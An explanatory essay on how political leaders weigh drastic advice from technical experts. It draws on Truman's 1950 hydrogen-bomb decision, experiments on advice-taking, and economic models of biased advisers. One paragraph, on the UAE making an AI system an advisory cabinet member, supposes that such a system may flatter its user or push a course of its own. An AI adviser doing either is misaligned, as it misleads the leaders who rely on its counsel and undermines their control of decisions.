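# How leaders filter extreme recommendations from trusted technical advisers

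## Leaders, technical advisers and extreme recommendations

Heads of government depend on scientists and engineers for knowledge they lack, and those advisers sometimes propose drastic measures, such as building a new class of weapon, promising never to build one, or launching a first strike. Leaders have adopted some of these proposals, scaled back others and rejected the rest. Historians have studied such decisions one at a time, psychologists have run experiments on how people take advice, and economists have modelled advisers who have interests of their own.

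On 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting, three officials gave President Harry Truman a two-page recommendation on the hydrogen bomb. Nobody yet knew how to build the weapon, which was expected to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Truman's advisers were split. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee, a panel of eminent scientists led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had opposed developing it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to go ahead. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons development, had divided three to two against. According to a 1982 account in The New York Review of Books by McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?", saw everyone nod, and replied that in that case there was no choice. The exchange is second-hand and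 comes from an assistant to Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, who probably heard it from Acheson.

Leaders consult experts on matters they cannot judge alone, but must then judge whether to follow the advice. This difficulty is barely noticeable with routine proposals but becomes acute with extreme ones, and in 1950 there were trustworthy people on both sides. What decides whether a leader adopts, scales back or rejects such a proposal?

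### Leader, adviser and trust

The leader has the authority to decide and may accept or refuse advice. A technical adviser is someone, usually a scientist or an engineer, whom the leader consults for specialist knowledge he or she lacks. Expertise on one part of a question does not carry over to the rest, and some advisers admit this. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs* reproduces a memorandum in which Henry Smyth, a physicist on the Atomic Energy Commission, gave Truman his views on the military balance, world opinion and diplomacy. Smyth added that eight years of thinking about such questions had left him "keenly aware of my lack of special competence in this field".

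Officials now consult AI systems too. In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates decided to make an AI system an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026, with "technical advice" among its duties (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*). In January 2026 the cabinet's secretary-general insisted that authority must stay with humans (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). It is a separate question whether the checks that leaders use on human advisers also work on an AI system, which may flatter its user (sycophancy) or push a course of its own (advocacy).

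A leader may trust an adviser's competence, believing that the adviser knows the subject. The leader may also trust the adviser's honesty, believing that the adviser reports what he or she really thinks and holds back nothing that matters, or trust that the adviser shares the leader's aims.

Leaders can trust an adviser's technical competence but distrust his aims. Before 1949, Bundy notes, the judgment of Oppenheimer's committee had almost always settled scientific and technical questions about the bomb, so its competence was hardly in dispute. In 1954 a government board held a hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance. Its chairman, Gordon Gray, called Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb irrelevant, but he also required anyone advising on such policy to have "a genuine conviction" that the country needed the strongest possible offensive forces. Technical competence could not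 satisfy that requirement, and Bundy thought President Eisenhower, then in office, would not have met it.

A leader's personal liking for an adviser is a poor guide to how the leader will respond to the adviser's recommendations. Truman liked David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, but still cut him short when he voiced his regrets at the seven-minute meeting.

### Three senses of "extreme"

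A recommendation can be extreme because it is far from the leader's first opinion. This gap, called the advice distance, can be wide even when the proposal is cheap and harmless. A recommendation can also be extreme because it is far from what other advisers propose, whatever the leader thinks. Finally, it can be extreme because it has very high stakes or would be hard to undo, even if everyone favours it.

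A recommendation is often extreme in one of these senses but not in another. Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners in the minority, wanted an effort comparable to the wartime programme that had produced the first atomic bombs. The stakes were very high, but the proposal was not far from Truman's own leaning. In October 1949 he had already encouraged Strauss, through an aide, to bring the matter forward for an early decision.

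Advice to hold back can be as extreme as advice to act. Six members of the General Advisory Committee wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced" and asked for an unqualified commitment against it. The United States had just learned of the first Soviet atomic explosion, and the Joint Chiefs thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the new weapon. A public promise not to build it, whatever the Soviets did, was far from both their position and the president's. Two other members, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, took a position nearer the middle and proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to build such weapons.

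Truman's advisers disagreed about whether the promise was also hard to undo. Smyth told him that a negative decision was "more easily reversed" than one to go ahead at full speed. Strauss believed the opposite, because if the United States had waited for a Soviet test before starting, it might never have had time to catch up. The physicist Herbert York later compared the two countries' actual tests and concluded that there would have been enough time. Bundy accepts York's technical case but argues that a president who had renounced the bomb and then faced an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have suffered severe political damage at home. Truman therefore could not judge reversibility from the proposal alone, since it depended partly on engineering and partly on politics.

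### What advisers supply

Advisers give a leader information, a definition of the problem and a recommendation. Most advice mixes the three, so a leader who is persuaded by one can easily accept the others too.

The memorandum of November 1949 separates technical information from recommendations unusually clearly. All five commissioners agreed that the bomb had a better than even chance of working, that it would probably take at least three years to develop, and that the Soviet Union could probably build one in a comparable time. But they disagreed on what to do, and three advised Truman against development "at this time". The other two, Strauss and Gordon Dean, advised secret talks with Moscow on international control, and going ahead with the bomb if those talks failed and the military concurred.

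Much of the disagreement was over how to define the problem. Lilienthal asked whether the bomb would add to the country's overall strength and serve its policy of working for peace. Dean asked what would happen if only the Soviet Union had it. At the January meeting, Truman asked whether the Russians could build it. That put the problem in Dean's terms, and the agreed information all but answered the question. Bundy regards this narrowing as the real failure. A leader who lets others define the problem loses some of the possible answers. In this case, nobody developed the Fermi and Rabi pledge into a proposal for a ban on thermonuclear tests, which each country could have monitored from a distance, so no such proposal reached the president.

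To rely on an adviser's information, a leader must trust the adviser's competence and honesty. To rely on a recommendation, the leader must also trust that the adviser shares their aims, because a recommendation includes a judgement about which risks are worth taking, and for what. The commissioners knew they were offering more than information. They told Truman that their role in this case "should be more than that of experts" on cost, feasibility and the use of materials, and they went on to discuss diplomacy and public opinion. Truman could accept their estimates without accepting their conclusions.

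### What becomes of a recommendation

A filter is any step, mental or organisational, by which a leader reduces, delays, tests or refuses a recommendation. A private doubt is a filter, and so is a rule that every proposal must pass through a committee. When a recommendation reaches the leader, it can meet one of five ends:

- The leader adopts it. In 1941 Franklin Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science, to make an atomic bomb a top priority.
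- The leader adopts part of it. Lilienthal did not stop the hydrogen bomb, but he did get a general review of military and diplomatic policy, which Acheson wrote into the recommendation as a concession to him.
- The leader tries it in stages, and commits to each step only after seeing the result of the last.
- The leader sends it to another adviser.
- The leader refuses it, as Truman refused the unqualified renunciation that Oppenheimer's majority wanted.

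Trying a proposal in stages filters it only if the leader is prepared to stop between them, because the first stage can commit the leader to the second. Truman formally chose a staged approach to the hydrogen bomb. In a letter to Lilienthal, now in the *Papers of Harry S Truman, President's Secretary's Files*, he ordered work on the weapon's technical feasibility and left the scale and pace of that work for the commission and the Defense Department to settle together. In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said only that the commission would "continue its work". The officials who drafted the recommendation saw the danger. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the policy review that came out of Lilienthal's concession, quotes their question whether a feasibility programme "prejudges the more fundamental decisions". Acheson expected that proof of feasibility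 would lead promptly to production, but Truman did not wait for proof. By early March, more than two years before the first test, he had secretly ordered an all-out effort.

Sending a proposal elsewhere has a similar weakness, because it works best with a second adviser who has separate information and no stake in the first one's proposal. In November 1949 Truman gave the question to a committee of Acheson, Lilienthal and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense. Lilienthal had already signed a recommendation against the bomb, and Johnson sent the chiefs' case for it directly to the president. The two clashed so badly at their first session that Acheson stopped holding meetings and shuttled between them. Only Acheson came close to being an independent second adviser, and he had no time for a thorough inquiry of his own.

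Subordinates can also filter recommendations, and the leader may not know that they have done so. In early 1952 Bush became convinced that the first thermonuclear test would end any chance of keeping the world free of such weapons. He took his case privately as high as Acheson, who thought the programme had too much momentum to stop, and it went no further.

### Two errors

A leader can adopt bad advice or refuse good advice. Guarding against one error tends to invite the other, and a little arithmetic shows how. Let *p* be the leader's estimate of the probability that the advice is sound. Let *G* be what the country gains if the leader adopts sound advice instead of refusing it, and *L* what it loses if the leader adopts unsound advice. Adopting is the better bet when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as

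*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

If adopting a wrong recommendation would do nine times as much harm as adopting a right one would do good, the leader should be more than 90 per cent sure the recommendation is right before adopting it. If the harm and good would be equal, anything above 50 per cent is enough.

High stakes alone therefore do not justify refusal, because the bar for acceptance stays the same if *G* grows in proportion to *L*. Irreversibility raises the bar because a leader who cannot undo a mistake bears the whole of *L*, while a staged trial lowers it by capping the loss. A leader who becomes more sceptical of everything will adopt less bad advice but also refuse more good advice. Reducing both errors requires information that helps distinguish sound proposals from unsound ones, which is the main argument for a second source.

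The formula does not help find the numbers. In 1949 the advisers disagreed about the size of the loss on either side.

### Why cases mislead

Most of what is known about how leaders handle extreme advice comes from a few famous episodes, which are not a representative sample. Historians can find far more records of decisions that changed the world than of drastic proposals that an aide quickly shelved. The sample also over-represents governments with more open records. The Soviet Union decided to build a hydrogen bomb at about the same time as the United States, but Bundy could not say exactly when Stalin and his scientists agreed on it. He studied the American side "simply because that is where we can look".

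Hindsight also affects how people judge the cases that do survive. About a quarter of a century after Truman's decision, York concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the overruled scientists had been basically right, which would mean Truman refused good advice. Bundy thinks that Truman chose correctly given the evidence and the question before him, but that the question was a bad one. Strauss remained sure that the decision had come just in time. York could draw on the record of both countries' tests, which no adviser had in 1949. Roosevelt's decision of 1941 raises a different problem, because he acted on a fear of what Hitler might be building that turned out to be false. A fair verdict on the advice has to rest on what the leader and the advisers could have known then, which is hard to reconstruct for people who already know the outcome.

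The most troublesome possibility is that the leader had made up his mind before the advice came. Truman complained that the military establishment was "blitzing" him into the bomb, but History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* suggests that he had little doubt about what he would decide. By 19 January he had told Acheson that the chiefs' position "made good sense" and that he wanted the committee's report soon, so Acheson hurried the draft along. When the three men recommended twelve days later that he proceed, he had already influenced their advice to some extent. Counting the seven-minute meeting as a case of a leader following advice would therefore partly reverse cause and effect. Experimenters can avoid this problem by asking people for an answer before showing them any advice, then measuring how far the answer moves.

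## Why advice far from a leader's own view counts for less

The standard experiment on advice-taking has three steps. A participant answers a factual question, sees another person's answer to it, and then answers again. The participant is free to use the advice or ignore it, and usually earns a small bonus for accuracy. Psychologists express the movement between the two answers as the weight of advice:

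weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that he or she adopted it whole.

In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked people for the dates of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. If a participant first answers 1905, learns that an adviser said 1830, and settles on 1885, they have moved 20 years across a gap of 75, so the weight of advice is 20/75, or about 0.27. Splitting the difference would have given 1867 or 1868, closer to the actual opening in 1869.

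Splitting the difference is a sensible default when nobody knows which of two people is the better judge. Independent guesses often err in opposite directions, so averaging them cancels part of the error. By that standard people take too little advice, a tendency psychologists call egocentric discounting. In Yaniv's first study, 30 students answered 15 questions each and received advice from earlier students who were about as accurate as they were. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, where 0.5 means splitting the difference, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. Across 129 samples from similar experiments, with 17,296 participants, the average weight is 0.39.

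On ordinary questions, discounting advice reduces accuracy only slightly. Most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all, which cut the students' average error from 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculated that the best weight for the advice would have averaged 0.44, more than the students gave it, but using the best weight on every question would have reduced the errors by only another 3 to 6 per cent.

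Yaniv attributes this discounting to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for the adviser's. This fits the finding that the better-informed half of the students, who presumably had more reasons for their opinions, gave advice a weight of 0.20, against 0.33 for the rest. Yaniv doubts that people were simply committed to their first answers, because they answered in private, earned money for accuracy and did not have to justify their answers. Heads of government, however, must defend their decisions and lose face when they change course, so commitment may add to the discounting that comes from not knowing the adviser's reasons.

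### The effect of distance

In a second study, Yaniv gave 48 people advice that was near their first answer, at an intermediate distance or far away, with average gaps of 24, 50 and 94 years. Among the better-informed half, the weight of advice fell from 0.33 to 0.27 to 0.17 as the distance grew. The less-informed half showed no clear pattern, with weights of 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49. A third study, with 76 people, used advice that a computer generated by adding or subtracting a set number of years. The weight fell with distance in both halves, from 0.31 to 0.23 among the better informed and from 0.38 to 0.30 among the less informed.

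Half of the made-up advice pointed towards the true date and half pointed away from it, so Yaniv could check whether people could tell good distant advice from bad. The better-informed participants gave distant advice a weight of 0.27 when it was helpful and 0.18 when it was misleading. The less-informed participants gave it a weight of 0.29 when it was helpful and 0.34 when it was misleading. The less-informed group had done better with near and intermediate advice, so this reversal may be due to chance in a small sample. But a leader facing a technical adviser resembles the less-informed group.

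Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) pointed out in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* that three bands of distance are too coarse to show the shape of the relation between distance and the use of advice. They ran six experiments with 344 students. In the first, 27 students each made 60 estimates of the distance between two European capitals. The students believed their advice came from someone who had finished seventh out of 100 in an earlier round, but a computer produced it by raising or lowering the student's own estimate by between 5 and 75 per cent. Later experiments extended the range to 150 per cent, used calorie counts and historical dates, and compared the good adviser with one who had supposedly finished 78th.

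The weight of advice first rose with distance and then declined, with a peak in the combined data at about 64 per cent. Students usually kept their original answer when the advice was very close to it. In the first experiment, they did so about 80 per cent of the time when the advice differed by only 5 per cent, but their confidence still went up. An adviser who nearly agrees with a leader may therefore make the leader more confident without changing the leader's view. That extra confidence is justified only if the adviser reached the same view independently.

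The decline beyond the peak was shallow. Schultze and colleagues' coefficients imply a weight of a little over 0.3 at the peak and somewhat under 0.3 at 150 per cent. When they tested the far range separately, the decline was statistically significant in three of the six experiments but not in the combined data.

Advice given a lower weight can still move someone further, because the weight is a share of the gap. A student who moves 30 per cent of the way towards advice 60 kilometres off shifts by 18 kilometres, while one who moves 20 per cent of the way towards advice 150 kilometres off shifts by 30. Schultze and colleagues found that absolute movement kept growing with distance, up to 150 per cent. Within that range, an adviser who exaggerated would have shifted the students further than one who reported honestly. Whether exaggeration still has this effect at greater distances depends on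 how much the listener trusts the adviser.

### When discounting is rational

Anyone who is unsure of an adviser is right, even if it can look stubborn, to give less weight to advice far from their own view. A worked example shows why.

Suppose the leader's estimate of some quantity is 0, with a standard deviation of 1, so the leader thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the truth lies between −1 and 1. The adviser may be sound or unsound, and the leader cannot tell which. A sound adviser reports the truth plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. An unsound adviser's report is unrelated to the truth and falls randomly around 0, with a standard deviation of 10.

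If the leader knew the adviser was sound, the right move would be to go halfway towards the report, because the two estimates would be equally precise. If the leader knew the adviser was unsound, the right move would be to stay put. A leader who does not know should move by

(*r* / 2) × P(sound | *r*),

where *r* is the report and P(sound | *r*) is the probability that the adviser is sound, given that he or she reported *r*. Bayes' rule supplies that probability:

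P(sound | *r*) = *t* × *S*(*r*) / [*t* × *S*(*r*) + (1 − *t*) × *U*(*r*)]

Here *t* is the leader's trust before hearing the report. *S*(*r*) measures how likely a sound adviser is to report *r*. It is a normal density with a variance of 2, which combines the leader's own uncertainty and the adviser's noise. *U*(*r*) is the corresponding normal density for an unsound adviser, with a variance of 100.

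Suppose a leader is 90 per cent sure that an adviser is sound, then hears a report of 5. A sound adviser would very seldom give a number so far from 0, whereas an unsound one would do so quite often and is about 65 times as likely to report 5. The odds that the adviser is sound therefore fall from 9:1 to 9:65, a probability of about 12 per cent. The leader should move by 2.5 × 0.12, or about 0.31.

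| Report | Chance adviser is sound (trust was 90%) | Leader moves by | Chance adviser is sound (trust was 99%) | Leader moves by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.49 | 99.8% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 88% | 1.31 | 99% | 1.48 |
| 5 | 12% | 0.31 | 60% | 1.51 |

A leader with 90 per cent trust in an adviser moves most in response to a report of about 3.3. Beyond that the effect falls sharply, so a report of 5 moves the leader less than a report of 1. Trust matters most when the advice is extreme, since raising it to 99 per cent barely changes the effect of a report of 1 but multiplies the effect of a report of 5 by about five. A leader's record of following an adviser on routine questions is therefore weak evidence of how the leader will respond to a drastic proposal, because leaders with 90 and 99 per cent trust respond almost identically to routine advice.

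The leader's confidence in their own view matters just as much. Suppose the standard deviation of the leader's estimate is 2 instead of 1, and trust is again 90 per cent. A report of 5 then moves the estimate by 3.16 instead of 0.31, because the report is less surprising, which leaves the adviser 79 per cent likely to be sound, and because the leader's own estimate deserves less weight. Discounting extreme advice is therefore only as reasonable as the leader's confidence in that estimate. The leader in the original example puts the chance that the truth exceeds 4 at about one in 30,000, and few people can justify that much certainty about a technical field they do not know.

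The students in Schultze and colleagues' experiments showed no such collapse, perhaps because the advice was never extreme enough. A student whose estimate could easily be out by half would see advice 150 per cent away as about three standard deviations off, and in the example, movement towards the advice is still rising at that distance. Schultze and colleagues accept that they might have found a fall at greater distances.

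Their comparison of good and poor advisers bears more directly on trust. In the fourth experiment, with 104 students, the good adviser produced more absolute movement than the poor one, and the difference grew with distance, as the example predicts. The example also predicts a growing difference in the weight of advice, but the experiment did not find one. The experiments support the claim that trust adds more movement when advice is distant, but not the sudden loss of influence.

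### How advisers lose credibility

In the example, the report of 5 cuts the leader's trust from 90 to 12 per cent before anyone has checked whether the report is true. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested whether people judge sources this way. They asked 131 people to rate the reliability of a speaker, such as a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, from 0 to 10. Participants then read a claim by that speaker and rated the speaker again. Some claims were expected, such as that drinking plenty is among the best remedies for a severe cough, while others were surprising, such as that valium is among the best remedies for one.

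Surprising claims lowered the speaker's rating by 1.1 points on average, and expected claims raised it by about half a point. When Collins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 people recruited online, expected claims again raised the rating, but surprising claims lowered it by only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. A further experiment with 416 people did not mention reliability. Participants read one claim by a speaker and then rated how convincing they found a second, unrelated one. They rated the second claim 0.64 points lower if the first had been surprising than if it had been expected. The evidence that a surprising claim damages its source's credibility is therefore fair but not strong, and the damage was modest.

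None of the participants knew that the surprising claims were false, only that they sounded unlikely. Leaders hearing a drastic proposal are usually in the same position, because they rarely find out in time whether a forecast about an unbuilt weapon or an unfought war was correct. Without a record of results, they can judge an adviser only by how plausible the advice seems, so a good proposal that sounds wild damages the adviser's credibility nearly as much as a foolish one.

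Distrust can make an adviser's support for a claim count against it. The unsound adviser in the worked example is merely uninformative, but some models of testimony allow for a source who is wrong more often than right. Collins and colleagues found signs of this effect. After learning that an unreliable speaker had made a claim, people found the claim less convincing than before, by 0.7 points in one experiment and 1.7 in another. A drastic proposal from a distrusted adviser could therefore move the leader in the opposite direction. Most experiments on advice-taking would miss this effect because researchers usually record a negative weight as zero.

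An adviser's good reputation may also be easier to lose than to gain. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured how much weight people gave to advisers in three studies and how much they would pay for advice in a fourth. Participants quickly formed a view of an adviser. Yaniv and Kleinberger link the greater ease of losing a reputation to a general tendency to give bad information about a person more weight than good.

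The worked example produces the same asymmetry without any such tendency. A report of 1 multiplies the odds that the adviser is sound by about 5.5, while a report of 5 divides them by about 65. After one report of 5, an adviser who started at 90 per cent trust would need three reports of 1, on three new questions, to get back above 90 per cent. An adviser with one drastic idea and many ordinary ones may therefore reasonably keep the drastic one from the leader.

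Advisers also take a risk when they repeat or revise a proposal. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) studied experts who advise citizens several times as evidence builds up. Citizens took consistent advice as a sign of bias and revised advice as a sign of ignorance. In theory, people with no information of their own should have followed the expert completely, but in the experiments even they did not always do so. Those with their own information used it to screen out incorrect advice, so their resistance did not leave them worse off overall. Compliance largely recovered when the adviser was an algorithm.

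Some people are slower to drop an adviser. In *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues had people choose between financial advisers online. Some participants judged the quality of advice by irrelevant signals, and participants showed some tendency to stay with the adviser they had chosen.

### Does power make people take less advice?

Unlike most experimental participants, leaders have power, which could make them take more advice or less. Powerful people depend less on others and tend to be more confident, which should make them take less advice. But they also focus well on whatever serves their goals, so they should take more advice when their goal is accuracy. See, Morrison and colleagues (2011) set out both arguments in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* and tested them in four studies.

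See and colleagues ran four studies of power and advice-taking. In the first, a survey, 208 people about to start a graduate business course, most of them still working, rated their own power and confidence, and their co-workers rated how readily they took advice. In the second, the researchers measured participants' sense of power and then gave them an advice-taking task. In the last two, they manipulated participants' sense of power. In all four, people with more power took less advice, apparently because they were more confident in their own judgement. In the fourth study, the more powerful participants also gave less accurate final answers.

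Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, asked whether powerful people listen to experts. In their first experiment, 107 students guessed the weight of people in photographs. Some then wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power over somebody, others about a time when somebody had power over them, and the rest about a trip to the supermarket. They all then received advice and guessed again. Those who had recalled having power relied less on the advice.

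Later experiments varied the adviser's expertise. Participants who felt they had little power, and those who felt neither powerful nor powerless, gave experts more weight than novices, but those who felt powerful discounted both alike. Tost and colleagues argue that an expert threatens a powerful person's standing and so provokes competition. When the researchers led powerful participants to feel cooperative towards the adviser, these participants also gave experts more weight than novices.

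The basic finding is fairly secure, since both teams reached it by experiment and the workplace survey is consistent with it. The claim that powerful people cannot tell experts from novices rests on Tost and colleagues' paper alone. Recalling an episode of power in a few sentences is also very different from holding high office for years.

If the basic finding does apply to heads of government, it matters most for extreme advice. In the worked example, a leader whose own view had a standard deviation of 2 moved by 3.16 in response to a report of 5, while one with a standard deviation of 1 moved by only 0.31. For a report of 1, the two leaders moved by about 0.8 and 0.5. Any extra confidence that comes with office would therefore do little harm on routine questions, but it could lead a leader to disregard a drastic warning almost completely.

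### From students to heads of government

*Power, Confidence, and Decision-Making*, See and Morrison's summary for New York University, extends their result to chief executives and "presidents of countries". There are several reasons to be careful with that step, one of which is that the professionals in their survey were 28 on average and had an average of seven people reporting to them.

A student can move 39 per cent of the way from 1905 to 1830, but a leader has to accept or refuse many proposals whole, such as a first strike. Some proposals can be adopted in part, as when Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb's feasibility. The decision on an all-or-nothing proposal depends on whether the leader thinks the advice is likely enough to be sound, given the possible loss and gain. A gradual loss of trust can therefore lead to outright refusal. When the estimated likelihood has fallen to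 12 per cent, as it does after a report of 5, the possible gain would have to be more than seven times the possible loss to justify accepting the proposal.

In the typical experiment, participants also received only an estimate from their adviser, with no argument for it, and in 111 of the 129 samples they dealt with the adviser through a computer. Schultze and colleagues suggest that if advisers could explain themselves, the quality of the explanation might matter more than the distance of the advice. If people discount advice because they do not know the adviser's reasons, as Yaniv's theory holds, hearing those reasons should reduce the discount. A scientist with an hour of a president's time may therefore have more influence than the experiments imply.

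Leaders can also ask someone else, which the standard experiment does not allow. In *Seeking advice*, Hütter and Ache (2016) asked participants to estimate the calories in dishes and let them collect as many further opinions as they liked. People collected more opinions when the first piece of advice was far from their own estimate, and they revised their estimates more when they had collected more. The distant advice was typically off by half the true value, which is within the range where Schultze and colleagues found that people still gave advice more weight as its distance from their own view grew. People might not be as curious about an outlandish proposal.

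Consulting more people helps less if the leader ignores those who disagree. Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007), in *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, found that people who received several opinions improved their answers, but by less than they could have. Schultze and colleagues report that participants in that work tended to drop the opinions furthest from their own and average the rest. A leader who did the same would hear from a wide range of advisers but disregard extreme recommendations, good or bad.

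Leaders also face different kinds of questions from students guessing dates. People who know nothing in particular about an adviser give the advice an average weight of 0.35 on questions with a definite answer and 0.55 on uncertain or subjective ones. Whether to build a new weapon is an uncertain question, so leaders might be more open to advice than the students were. But people may hold their views on matters of value more firmly than their guesses about dates.

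Genetic counselling is closer to a leader's situation in some ways, since the adviser is an expert, the stakes are high and the decision is hard to reverse. Yaniv cites a 1989 literature review by Seymour Kessler that concluded that counselling does not dramatically change people's decisions about having children. Their intentions before counselling were the best predictor of their decisions afterwards. But these decisions depend largely on values, which a geneticist's knowledge cannot settle, so people who keep to their intentions after hearing the facts have not necessarily failed to take advice.

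Finally, the experimenters chose the advisers, whereas leaders often choose their own, may have known them for years, and may start with far more trust than a student gives a stranger. In the worked example, a leader who is 99.9 per cent sure that the adviser is sound moves 2.35 in response to a report of 5, almost as far as a leader who is certain. At that level of trust, distance filters out very little, and bad advice from a confidant gets through almost as easily as good advice.

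## How an adviser's known leanings change what a recommendation tells the leader

The unsound adviser in the worked example erred at random. Real advisers more often lean one way, and the leader usually knows which. An air force general may tend to favour bombing, for example, and a disarmament negotiator talks. The leader can allow for a known leaning, but the adviser can foresee this and exaggerate to compensate. Economists have worked out how much the leader can still learn from the recommendation when this happens.

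### What a biased expert can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled an expert who knows something the leader does not and wants a somewhat different decision. Both know how far apart their aims are. The expert can say anything without penalty and the leader cannot check it, which economists call cheap talk.

Wolitzky's MIT lecture *Cheap Talk* (2024) sets out the standard case. Suppose the right response to a threat lies somewhere between 0 (do nothing) and 1 (use everything), with every value equally likely, and only the adviser knows what it is. The leader wants to choose the right response, while the adviser wants the leader to choose that value plus *b*, the adviser's bias. Each suffers a loss equal to the square of the distance between the action taken and the one he or she wanted.

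Suppose *b* is 0.1. If the leader believed every report, an adviser who knew the truth was 0.5 would report 0.6 to get the action he or she wanted. A leader who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the adviser would report 0.7, and so on, which means the leader can't trust any precise figure.

A vague report can be. Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", with a cut-off *c* between them. On hearing "low", the leader's best action is the middle of the lower range, *c*/2. On hearing "high", it is the middle of the upper range, (1 + *c*)/2. The words keep their meaning only if an adviser who knows the truth is exactly *c* has no preference between these two actions, since otherwise advisers near the cut-off would use the wrong word. That adviser wants *c* + *b*, which must therefore lie halfway between the two actions:

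*c* + *b* = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which gives *c* = ½ − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1 the cut-off is 0.3, and the leader acts at either 0.15 or 0.65. If the truth is 0.95, the leader hears "high" and acts at 0.65, which is too weak for both of them. The adviser cannot fix this with a stronger phrase. If some phrase moved the leader to 0.95, an adviser who knew the truth was only 0.75 would use it too. The leader would learn to read the phrase as "above 0.7" and act at 0.85. Advisers with still milder news would then start using it, until it meant no more than "high" and the leader could not tell a dire emergency from a fairly serious problem.

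As the bias shrinks, the adviser can use more words, but they are not equally precise. Wolitzky's equations imply that each word must cover a range 4*b* wider than the one below it. With a bias of 0.01, the adviser can use seven words. The lowest covers about 2 per cent of the scale and the highest about 26 per cent. A hawk can therefore describe a small threat quite precisely but a large one only roughly. Extreme recommendations in the direction of an adviser's known leaning are the least precise. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the cut-off falls to zero and the leader learns nothing from the recommendation.

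On these assumptions, a leader does worse by filtering a mildly biased expert's advice than by obeying it. With no advice, the leader's average squared error is 0.083. It falls to 0.031 if an adviser whose bias is 0.1 says "low" or "high", and to 0.01 if the leader lets that adviser decide, because the action is then always off by just 0.1. But a head of government can seldom be sure that an adviser's bias is only 0.1. If it were 0.5, obeying would produce three times the average squared error of taking no advice.

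Sobel and Crawford proved that, for a wider class of preferences, the expert also in effect reveals only which range the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the leader does better as the expert's aims become more like the leader's.

An adviser who is biased on one question may still give good advice on another. Someone who wants a new weapon whatever the facts cannot tell the leader anything about whether to build it, but has no reason to lie about which of two designs is better. In Wolitzky's example, a seller knows what each of two goods is worth to a buyer. If the seller says only which is worth more to the buyer, the chance of a sale rises from a half to two-thirds, and both sides gain.

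A leader sometimes does better without a loyal adviser, because listening to one can make a biased expert less honest. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who can consult a well-informed but biased expert, a less competent ally, or both. Lying is risky for the expert if it would push the leader well past the action the expert wants. When the leader also listens to the ally, each report moves the leader less, so lying becomes safer.

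### Advice against type

A strong leaning can make an adviser more useful when a drastic proposal calls for a yes or a no, as many do. Calvert (1985) argued in *The value of biased information* that a rational leader may do best by consulting a biased source, and Bayes' rule explains why.

Suppose the leader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that force is warranted. A hawk urges force in 90 per cent of the cases where it is warranted and 60 per cent of those where it is not. A dove urges it in 40 per cent and 5 per cent of them. If the hawk urges force, the chance that it is warranted becomes

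(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66, or about 27 per cent.

If the dove urges force, it becomes

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.12, or about 67 per cent.

The hawk is only 1.5 times as likely to urge force when it is warranted as when it is not, while for the dove the ratio is eight. The table also includes an even-handed adviser, who is right 70 per cent of the time, whether or not force is warranted.

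| Adviser | Chance force is warranted if the adviser urges it | Chance if the adviser opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 27% | 6% |
| Even-handed | 37% | 10% |
| Dove | 67% | 14% |

Which adviser is worth consulting depends on how sure the leader needs to be. The dove can persuade a leader who must be 50 per cent sure before using force, but the hawk and the even-handed adviser cannot. Only the hawk's opposition would stop a leader who would use force at anything above 8 per cent. Each leader therefore learns something useful only from the adviser who shares his or her leaning. Calvert concluded that under certain reasonable circumstances a rational decision maker should listen only to like-minded people.

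Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy and to three historical decisions. She argued that a biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation can warn a leader of a proposal's harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

This can be consistent with the finding that surprising claims make a speaker less credible, because a claim can be surprising either because it is far from what the leader believes or because it is far from what the adviser usually says. When a dove urges force, the leader can rule out a liking for force as an explanation if the advice is bad, though the dove may still be mistaken about the facts.

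Experiments provide some evidence that people reason this way, though they concern voters judging leaders. *Foreign Policy Appointments* (Malis, 2023) cites one by Trager and Vavreck in which independent voters harshly penalised Democratic presidents for staying out of a conflict but rewarded Republican presidents for the same choice. In another, by Mattes and Weeks, people tended to see a hawkish leader who made a conciliatory move as a moderate, and a dovish leader who did so as an extreme pacifist.

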